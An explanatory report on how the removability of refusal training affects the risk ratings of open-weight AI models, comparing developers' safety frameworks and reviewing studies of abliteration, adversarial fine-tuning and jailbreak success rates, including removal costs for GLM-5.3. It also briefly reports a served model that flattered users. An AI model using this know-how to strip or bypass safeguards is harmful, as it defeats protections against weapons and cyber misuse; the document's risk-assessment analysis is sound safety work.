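# How removable refusal training changes the risk rating of open-weight AI models

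## Thresholds, safeguards and released weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main products on their own servers and offer access through an app or a programming interface. Before releasing a powerful model either way, many developers rate how much it could help someone cause severe harm, usually through biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The rating commonly depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the parameters can undo that training, so a developer who counts it as a safeguard may underestimate an open-weight model's risk.

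### Weights, refusals and other protections

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models no outsider can use, through models available via chat apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights the public can download. At the most open end, the developer also releases the training data and code. Only these models are "open source" in the strict sense, though people often use the term for any model they can download.

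Making the weights public is the step that matters most for misuse. Before then, a developer can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer can do none of these things to the copies other people hold once the weights are public.

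After its initial training, a model has broad abilities and no built-in tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add that tendency with further training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, describes the usual methods in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). In one, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals. In another, people, or sometimes an AI system working from written principles, compare different answers to the same question, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward signal. Using such methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training.

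A well-known limit of refusal training is that it changes how a model behaves but leaves its underlying capabilities in place, so any knowledge behind a refused answer is still in the weights. A clever prompt or adversarial fine-tuning may bring it out. Adversarial fine-tuning means training a released model further to strip its refusals or make it better at something harmful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusals.

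A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, so the user is the attacker. In agent hijacking, the user is typically the victim, and the attacker plants instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent reads while it works. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls this indirect prompt injection.

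Refusal training is a model-level safeguard, which means it is part of the weights and is copied with them. Removing dangerous material from the training data is also a model-level safeguard, but it aims to prevent the model from ever acquiring the ability. System-level safeguards sit around the model. They include classifiers (smaller programs, often AI models themselves, that screen inputs and outputs), account monitoring, identity checks and bans. All of these need somebody to run them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, accordingly sorts protections by how much control the developer must have over the place where the model runs.

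OpenAI made the same distinction when it called the safety document for its open-weight gpt-oss models a "model card" rather than its usual "system card". It chose the name because other people would build the systems that use the models. The *gpt-oss model card* warns those developers that they may have to recreate the protections OpenAI runs around its own products themselves.

### The logic of a threshold framework

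A safety framework is a document in which a developer commits in advance to how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these twelve frameworks. All of them provide for safeguards at deployment, and nine set explicit capability thresholds. The wording differs considerably between companies, but the procedure is fairly uniform.

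1. The developer measures capability. It tests what the model can do in a dangerous domain and tries to draw out the model's full ability, before counting any safeguards. A refusal during the test would look much like an inability, which is why the effort to draw out the ability matters.
2. It compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has judged could enable severe harm. A typical one is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon.
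3. If the model is over the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards. Below it, ordinary protections will do.
4. The developer tests the safeguards and judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place. If that is still too high, it holds the model back.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds in sequence. The first applies to a model's capabilities alone, while the second takes safeguards into account and determines whether the model is released. A model can therefore be well over the first threshold and still be released to the public if its safeguards are good enough.

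"Good enough" depends on who is attacking. For an attacker *a*, the fourth step comes down to

R(a) = f( C(a), S(a) )

where C(a) is the capability the attacker can reach, S(a) stands for the safeguards that still work after the attacker has done their best to get round them, and R(a) is the residual risk. R rises with C and falls as S gets stronger. The total risk also depends on how many such attackers there are and how much harm they intend. Nobody computes this to two decimal places, and Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds at all. Some developers have begun building rough models of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these may combine data on how much effort it takes to defeat each safeguard with expert estimates of how many adversaries there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying.

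Zhang argues that developers too often leave the attacker unstated or describe them inconsistently, and proposes that they specify six of the attacker's attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because, as the relation above shows, a safeguard's strength depends on who is attacking it. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a funded group with a machine-learning engineer.

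### One model released in two ways

Suppose a developer tests its new model on 100 tasks that require hacking skill and has set its threshold at 60. The model solves 63 with its refusals disabled but only 8 with them on, because it declines most of the rest. The 55-task difference is the safety gap, the dangerous performance that the safeguards prevent. Because the score of 63 is just over the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards and a judgement of residual risk.

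The developer first serves the model through a monitored interface. Of 1,000 harmful requests, some plain and some written as jailbreaks, refusal training stops 900. Classifiers catch 95 of the remaining 100, so five get an answer. Five may be a slight underestimate, because requests that get past the refusals may also be more likely than average to get past the classifiers. The developer can also trace the 995 blocked requests to the accounts that sent them and close those accounts. If a new jailbreak starts circulating after launch, the developer can retrain the classifiers and deploy the new version to every user at once. The developer might reasonably conclude that the residual risk is acceptable, even if the model has dangerous capabilities.

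Six months later the developer publishes the same weights.

| Who is asking | Requests still answered after refusal training | Requests still answered after classifiers | Can the developer cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the monitored interface | 100 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | Yes |
| A downloader who runs the weights as published | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | No |
| A downloader who removes the refusals | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | No |

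Refusal training still gives some protection when a downloader leaves the model unchanged, but classifiers help only if the downloader chooses to install them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says it is worthwhile for developers to ship classifiers with the weights, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give honest companies something to build into their products. It also says they are trivial to disable. The figure of 100 is also less reliable than it looks, because someone running the model on their own machine can try repeated jailbreaks with nobody watching and no account to lose.

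None of the safeguards in the example work against a downloader who removes the refusals, so S(a) is roughly zero and the residual risk is whatever the model's capability allows. Even 63 may underestimate that capability, because the developer measured the model as it stood, while this attacker can train it further on hacking material, connect it to better tools and perhaps get it to 70. Publication therefore increases capability as well as weakening the safeguards. The developer needs to estimate the worst-case capability, which is the most that a capable adversary could get out of the weights after modifying them.

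Few people may belong in the third row, because running and retraining the largest models takes serious hardware and expertise. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect this barrier to concentrate the danger among well-resourced actors. But only one person has to remove a model's refusals, and only once. That person can upload the modified copy for unskilled users to download. This is already common practice. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Running a very large model still costs a lot, which protects against attackers with little money for as long as computing stays expensive.

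So the developer cannot apply the first rating to the second release, because the capability score is the same but most of the safeguards that made it tolerable are missing. The developer also cannot use the usual remedy for a model over the threshold, which is to add more protection around it. It can instead lower the capability itself, for instance by filtering the training data, widen access in stages and monitor each one, or decline to publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute ranks training-data curation among the most important techniques for open-weight models, together with audits in which testers have full access to the weights and can attack them as an adversary would.

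### Why nobody can undo a release

Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them and can at most slow their spread by halting downloads. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can get the file from anyone who kept or re-hosted it.

Patching fails for a related reason. Once a model's weights are public, users can choose whether to download a fixed version. Honest users may switch to it, but the people the fix is meant to stop have every reason to keep the old one. If a company instead serves the model from its own servers, a fix reaches everyone because they all in effect use the same copy.

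Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model it served itself. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the problem had been in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that, after release, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access if attackers fine-tune the models to get past their refusals.

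A developer that underrates the risk of a served model can correct the error within weeks, but the error is permanent once the weights are published. A published model's rating can also go out of date even if the original test was accurate. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for a particular task or letting it use more computing power on an answer. People who download a model can apply techniques developed after its release, so a model that scores 55 on release day, safely under the hypothetical threshold, may later exceed it. Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability levels that trigger further scrutiny should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

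### Marginal risk

The discussion so far has considered each model's risk in isolation. Developers often look instead at marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. If another developer's downloadable model already solves 62 of the 100 hacking tasks, releasing one that solves 63 gives attackers very little they did not have, even though the new model is over the threshold and has no safeguards that would survive tampering.

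Marginal risk is a sensible thing to assess, but it is hard to measure. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models and reviewed existing studies of misuse, including work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found the research insufficient to determine the marginal risk, partly because the studies had examined different parts of the question under different assumptions. As a result, some apparent disagreements between studies were not about the same thing.

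A developer also has to choose a baseline for measuring how much risk a new model adds. It can compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, say in 2023, or with what is available at the time of release. If the baseline moves with each release, several models can each add too little risk to raise concern but together add a lot, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented example, five developers in turn might each publish a model that completes two more hacking tasks than the last. The public would then have a model that completes ten more tasks, though no single release looked like a large increase. With open weights, this increase can't be reversed, because each release stays available and becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline avoids risk creep, but it can oblige a careful developer to hold back a model even when a nearly equal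 one has already been widely downloaded.

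## What developers' frameworks say about releasing weights

A developer can mistakenly rely on removable refusals at two points. It can leave them active while measuring what the model can do, and it can count them as a safeguard when judging the residual risk. Its safety framework should settle whether it may do either. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind have each written a framework. Signatories to the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write one, and the chapter lists what it must contain. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

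Companies revise these texts often. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it again in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Meta's Frontier AI Framework dates from February 2025, the EU Code from July 2025 and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025. The table compares those versions with Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework.

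| Framework | What the threshold measures | Refusals during capability tests | Published weights or later modification | Over the threshold, with no adequate safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability | Almost entirely removed | Testers fine-tune the model if OpenAI will release the weights | No release, with an exception if a rival has already released a comparable model |
| Amazon | Capability beyond what public tools offer | No explicit rule | Covers malicious fine-tuning by customers, but not publication | No deployment |
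| Meta | Risk that the model enables a particular catastrophe | No explicit rule | Tests must reflect the planned form of release | No release, or a halt to development |
| Google DeepMind | Capability, assuming no mitigations | No explicit rule | Notes that released weights let others remove safeguards | No release without an approved safety case |
| EU Code | Mainly capability | Testers match what attackers could do, including fine-tuning | Safeguards must suit the release strategy and withstand fine-tuning attacks | No release, or a restricted one |

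### Thresholds and release decisions

Most of these thresholds concern capability alone. Google DeepMind, for example, defines its critical capability levels as the points at which a model could, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI ties its two levels, High and Critical, to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, explains that a model reaching High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs tighter security inside the company and, before outsiders can use it, safeguards against misuse.

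Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release, which it could do because it runs the model on its own servers.

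Meta instead starts from the harm. It describes catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and asks how much a model would contribute to each. A model is "high" risk if it gives an attacker significant help towards a scenario and "critical" if it would uniquely enable the attacker to carry it out. If mitigations bring a model down from high to moderate, Meta may release it. Safeguards can therefore change Meta's rating, whereas at OpenAI a High model remains High however good its safeguards are, and they change only the release decision.

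Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks differ less for open-weight models than they appear to. If the developer assumes that an attacker will remove a model's refusals, those refusals can't lower its risk rating under Meta's framework or justify its release under OpenAI's. Under either framework, the result depends on whether the developer assesses the model with its refusals intact or removed.

### Which version the developer tests

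The hypothetical model in the earlier example was above the threshold with its refusals disabled and far below it with them enabled. If a framework doesn't specify which version to evaluate, the same model could therefore be rated above or below the threshold.

OpenAI's rule is the most explicit. Its testers are meant to approximate everything the expected attacker could extract from the model, by using a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools. They must also adapt the test to the access that outsiders will have. OpenAI's example is fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights, and it later fine-tuned gpt-oss in this way. The framework gives no details of the capability tests, as noted in the commentary on the second version, so OpenAI still decides which tasks to use and how much effort to put into the fine-tuning.

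The EU Code has a similar but more general requirement. When signatories test a model, they must match the methods that realistic misusers could use to draw out its abilities, including fine-tuning. If anyone can download the model, it is hard to see how a developer could meet this requirement by testing a version that still refuses, since removing the refusals can take little training.

Meta and Google DeepMind are less direct about testing models without refusals. Google DeepMind's testers add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Meta gives its test model the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use, and commits to checking whether risk would stay within its thresholds under the planned form of release. If Meta plans to publish the weights, this seems to require testing a version without refusals. But Meta doesn't say so explicitly,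 and a tester who added good tools to a model that still refused could claim to have followed the text.

Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what a model can do, followed by a separate evaluation of its safeguards. That order makes little sense unless the safeguards are off during the first stage. But Amazon doesn't state this as a rule, and its tests of an earlier model suggest that it doesn't always test with safeguards off.

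### Theft and publication

In their plans for preventing theft, Amazon and Google DeepMind both recognise that people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason for protecting the weights of models that reach a critical capability level. Amazon's security measures are meant to stop unauthorised people from reaching the weights or guardrails, because a malicious actor who did so could remove or bypass the protections and access the dangerous capability.

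The same reasoning applies to someone who downloads the weights with permission. Yet none of the four main parts of Amazon's framework mentions publishing them. The closest the framework comes is a commitment to train models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers.

The EU Code deals with publication more directly. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, and must withstand pressures that include fine-tuning attacks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, the Code steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

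The Code also exempts developers from guarding a model's weights against theft if the public can already download a more capable model. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluations, includes the same exemption. This is sensible enough for theft, since a thief would gain little. It doesn't settle whether the developer may publish the model, because the duty to keep risk acceptable still applies.

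Outsiders can check whether a developer followed such clauses only if it publishes the results of its assessments. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released the weights of its then most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which didn't commit the company to publishing one. Meta may have done the assessment internally, but outsiders couldn't tell whether its testers had taken the open release into account.

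### What a developer may do above the threshold

All five texts have roughly the same rule, that the developer holds back a model if it is too dangerous and no safeguard is good enough. Amazon won't deploy the model until it has found additional safeguards that work. Google DeepMind needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before deployment. Meta keeps a high-risk model inside the company while staff look for ways to reduce the risk, and stops development of a critical-risk model.

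The EU Code lists more options, including restricting access through licences, withdrawing the model and recalling it. Published weights can no longer be recalled, and a licence restrains only those who choose to obey it or fear being sued. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its framework's requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

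This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, and it is hard to apply to open weights. Suppose a rival's dangerous model is already on Hugging Face and OpenAI wants to publish one of similar ability. Better refusals would do little to set OpenAI's model apart once an attacker had removed them from both, so it is unclear how OpenAI's safeguards would still be more protective. OpenAI might point to dangerous material that it had kept out of the training data, or to weights that were harder to fine-tune for harm.

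Apart from that exception, a developer that wants to publish a model has little choice but to find that it is below the threshold. A company that has spent heavily on such a model therefore has a strong interest in a low capability score, which makes the lack of rules on refusals more serious. Concordia AI and Z.AI have since written a framework for open-weight models, but the companies compared here mostly apply frameworks written for served models.

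### Amazon's framework and Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, a text-only model for programming and agent work, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face. Amazon also sells access through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, so Ergo is available in both of the ways that the earlier example compared.

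Under its framework, Amazon has to test Ergo against three thresholds before deployment:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model crosses the threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one.
- For hacking, it crosses if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
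- For AI research, it crosses if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

If Ergo is below all three capability thresholds, Amazon can publish it. If it is above any of them, Amazon needs safeguards that prevent malicious actors from reliably drawing out the capability, and must test that the safeguards work.

Few of the safeguards that Amazon lists would pass such a test on downloaded weights. Its filters and incident response work only on Bedrock, and a downloader can undo the safety training. The remaining safeguards are the removal of dangerous training data and any resistance to malicious fine-tuning that Amazon has built in. Unless these are very strong, Amazon could publish Ergo under its framework only if it concluded that the model was below every threshold.

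Amazon's launch figures don't show how it reached such a conclusion. Amazon (2026) reported results from twelve benchmarks: seven for coding, two for science and machine learning, and three for professional work. Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and came first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests. None of the twelve benchmarks measures dangerous capabilities in weapons or hacking. Amazon's table also gives no results for a modified version of the model, either with its refusals removed or with further training on harmful material.

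The closest thing to evidence on any of the three thresholds is a machine-learning benchmark called FrontierML. Ergo scored 24.5 on it and Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, which gives some reason to doubt that Ergo could fully automate AI research. The lack of a hacking result matters more, because finding and exploiting software flaws takes many of the skills that Amazon advertises Ergo as having.

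Amazon may well have run the tests, since its framework requires capability and safeguard evaluations before deployment. The framework also commits the company to publishing information about them in a model's documentation at launch. But the benchmark table doesn't show whether Ergo scored far below the hacking threshold or just below it. A narrow margin would be worrying for an open-weight model, because other people can keep improving it.

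Amazon could also argue that Ergo adds little to what attackers already have. Amazon's weapons and hacking thresholds count only "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research and tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's table. If Kimi counts as a publicly available tool, Ergo's uplift might be small even if Ergo is dangerous in absolute terms. Amazon's text gives internet search as its example of an existing tool and doesn't specify whether other AI models count. If they do, the threshold rises every time someone publishes a stronger model, which allows risk to creep up over successive releases.

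The licence is the other protection that comes with the download. It lets people fine-tune, modify, redistribute and sell Ergo, but forbids deliberately bypassing its safeguards. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), published the day after the release, reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. People who use those versions breach the licence, so Amazon has grounds to act against those it can identify.

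Hardware is a more reliable obstacle for now. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type, so few people can run it at home. But individuals could rent the machines, as could a criminal group with a moderate budget.

### The earlier tests of Nova Premier

Amazon published much more about Nova Premier, a model it offers only as a service. According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the service filters each prompt, generates an answer and filters that answer before the customer sees it. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, tested the model against the same three thresholds and judged it safe for public release.

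The evaluation began with written tests of biology and chemistry. On multiple-choice questions meant to approximate hazardous knowledge, Nova Premier answered 84% correctly in biology and 66% in chemistry, two and three percentage points more than its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gains were larger on questions about practical laboratory work. Nova Premier found the right correction for a faulty procedure 48% of the time, compared with 34% for Nova Pro. On a harder test with open-ended answers, it scored 23%, compared with 10% for Nova Pro.

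Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave Nova Premier 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each response. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold.

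The model's refusals were clearly active during this test, which limits the results. The accuracy and completeness scores cover only the 78 direct answers. The model refused or deflected the other 42 prompts, so the experts could not judge how good full answers would have been. If the model tended to refuse the most dangerous questions, the scores leave out the answers that matter most. It answered many forbidden questions, so it may not have had this tendency, but only testing a version without refusals could settle this.

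The same problem is more obvious in the hacking tests. Krishna and colleagues gave Nova Premier forty capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string. The model showed more knowledge of security than Nova Pro but was no better at solving the challenges. Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign that greater knowledge hadn't made it more dangerous in practice.

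The individual attempts that Krishna and colleagues describe complicate that reading. In one challenge, the model planned a suitable attack, but Amazon's content filters blocked it before it could write the final code. In several others, it described a correct approach but didn't carry it out. They think safety training, rather than a lack of technical knowledge, probably explains this. If they are right, the model was better at hacking than its score indicated. But the model may also have been unable to finish, since describing an attack is much easier than making it work. A test with the filters off and the refusals removed would have shown which explanation was correct.

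Amazon's security teams also tried to get the model to help write malware that would evade detection and find unknown flaws in open-source software. Krishna and colleagues reported that its guardrails held up well, through refusals or content filters. This is useful evidence about the safeguards but weak evidence about capability, because testers can't see what a model could have done if it is stopped early.

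Testing the whole Nova Premier service was a reasonable way to measure residual risk, because customers use the model with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. Krishna and colleagues describe it as safe "under the current mitigation stack", meaning those three protections. It was a less suitable test of maximal capability, the first stage in Amazon's framework, because the safeguards had already influenced the results that were supposed to show whether the model needed them.

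If Amazon rated Ergo the same way, the rating would fit customers who use it through a filtered service but not people who download it. To rate the downloadable copies, Amazon would need to repeat the biology and hacking tests without filters, on a version trained not to refuse. To cover the worst case, it would also need to train that version on the dangerous tasks before testing it.

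## How far refusals can be removed and what remains

Experiments on models of very different sizes suggest that removing refusals is cheap and usually does little damage to the model. Removal isn't always complete, though, and it can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. A developer could reasonably count refusals as a lasting safeguard if removing them cost nearly as much as training a new model, or left the model much less capable.

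### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. That knowledge is spread across the weights, and much of it also has harmless uses. For example, finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the person asking wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. A developer therefore can't easily remove the dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest.

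Refusal training comes later and only has to change whether the model starts to answer or declines. This takes a comparatively small adjustment to the weights, and another small adjustment can reverse it.

Studies of models' internals support this explanation. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in chat models depended on a single pattern in those numbers. Suppressing the pattern made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions start answering them, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. Abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusal without retraining, builds on this finding.

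*Minionese* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages, describes later research showing that refusal is more complicated than earlier work suggested. One team found that many different patterns can each produce a refusal, which may explain why removal sometimes leaves a few refusals behind. Another team separated the internal signal that a request is harmful from the signal that leads the model to refuse. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal in place. This fits the idea that recognising harm is part of the model's general knowledge, and that a model can keep this ability even when it stops refusing.

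Developers have also tried to train dangerous knowledge out of finished models, a technique called unlearning. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* cites earlier research that found fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. Developers can instead keep the material out of the training data from the start, as Moonshot tried to do for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Measuring models before and after removal

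The research organisation FAR.AI built the toolkit to measure how much more dangerous a model is without its refusals. Its researchers tested Meta's Llama-3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion. They removed refusals by adversarial fine-tuning and by abliteration, then compared the modified models with the published ones on three measures.

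- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are meant to stand in for dangerous knowledge but are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable, which gave them an answer even when the model would have refused.
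- Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that a model goes along with. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,111 such requests, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A separate AI-based grader decided whether each response complied or refused.
- General quality is how well a model answers 100 harmless trivia questions, again with an AI model as the judge. It can reveal damage that a multiple-choice test misses.

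The researchers then multiplied the first two measures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

E = A × P

Here A is accuracy and P is compliance. A model scores zero if it refuses everything, even with high accuracy, or if it complies but gets every question wrong. The safety gap is E after refusals are removed minus E before.

The table gives the results for Llama-3 on biology. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5.

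| Measure | Published model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 55% for the smallest model, 85% for the largest | Little changed |
| Compliance | Usually under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Effective dangerous capability | Below 0.05 for most models | Much higher, and rising with size |
| General quality | Varies by model | Typically 10 to 30 points lower after fine-tuning, about the same after abliteration |

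The accuracy scores show that Meta's safety training left the knowledge in place. The published models did badly on the combined measure because they declined to answer. Once the researchers removed the refusals, anyone who asked could get that knowledge.

A simplified example illustrates why the gap grows with model size. If every model complied with 5% of harmful requests before removal and 95% after it, the smallest Llama would go from about 0.03 (0.55 × 0.05) to 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95), and the largest from about 0.04 to 0.81. The gap would be roughly 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, entirely because the larger model has more knowledge. The real compliance rates varied between models, so these are not the study's exact results, but the mechanism is the same.

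The "before" figures in this example barely differ. In the study, too, the published models' effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant across model sizes, because larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer that tested only the published versions could have concluded that a model with 405 billion parameters was hardly more dangerous than one with a billion. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards intact.

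Some developers seemed to be making this mistake in mid-2025. The researchers looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their safety tests. Meta and Alibaba appeared to have tested their models without trying to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1, its best-known model.

An attacker choosing a method will care how it affects the model's general quality. Fine-tuning made the models worse at answering harmless questions, although larger models lost less. Abliteration preserved quality at every size the researchers could test. Their hardware could not run abliteration on the largest Llama, so they fine-tuned a compressed version instead. The study therefore left open whether abliteration would damage a very large model.

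### What multiple-choice accuracy cannot show

A model can recognise the right answer among four options without being able to produce it unaided. Nova Premier scored far lower on Amazon's open-ended test than on its multiple-choice ones, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Accuracy of 85% on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon.

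A correct written answer is only part of what an attacker needs. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also has to obtain materials, carry out delicate work by hand and notice when a step has failed. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure these abilities, or whether a model could guide a beginner through weeks of such work and correct mistakes along the way.

Guessing also inflates the combined score. A model that answers at random scores about 25% on four-option questions. If it complied with 95% of harmful requests, its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.24, even though it had no useful knowledge.

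E may also be too high because accuracy and compliance are measured on different questions. The accuracy questions are harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous ones. They would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with answers written by experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers.

But the score can also be too low. Accuracy rises from 55% to 85% between the smallest and the largest Llama, which makes the large model look about one and a half times as useful. The real difference is probably much greater, because a model with a billion parameters struggles with long explanations and multi-step plans. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) also lists several attacks it did not include, and warns that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. The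 scores also leave out any further training on dangerous material, which OpenAI included when it tested gpt-oss.

The Llama results therefore show that the published models scored low mainly because they refused to answer, but they don't show that an abliterated Llama-3 could help anyone build a weapon.

### The cost of removal on GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a much more recent and capable model from the Chinese company Z.AI (Zhipu AI). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

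In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) compares three ways of getting past a model's refusals. A false cover story in the prompt worked in 64% of attempts. A trick that requires control over how the model runs worked in 92%, and an abliterated copy, whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, complied every time. Anthropic's customers can try the cover story too, but not the other two methods, because Anthropic doesn't give them the necessary access.

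The abliteration took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. Its performance on science questions didn't drop.

These figures partly answer the question that the Llama study left open. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and Anthropic removed nearly all its refusals for less than the price of a used car. The science result suggests that an attacker would keep the model's scientific knowledge, but it doesn't settle how much hacking ability survived. Breaking into a system takes a long series of actions, and a modified model might lose track halfway through even if its knowledge of chemistry were intact. Giving the original and the abliterated copy the same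 hacking tasks would test this directly.

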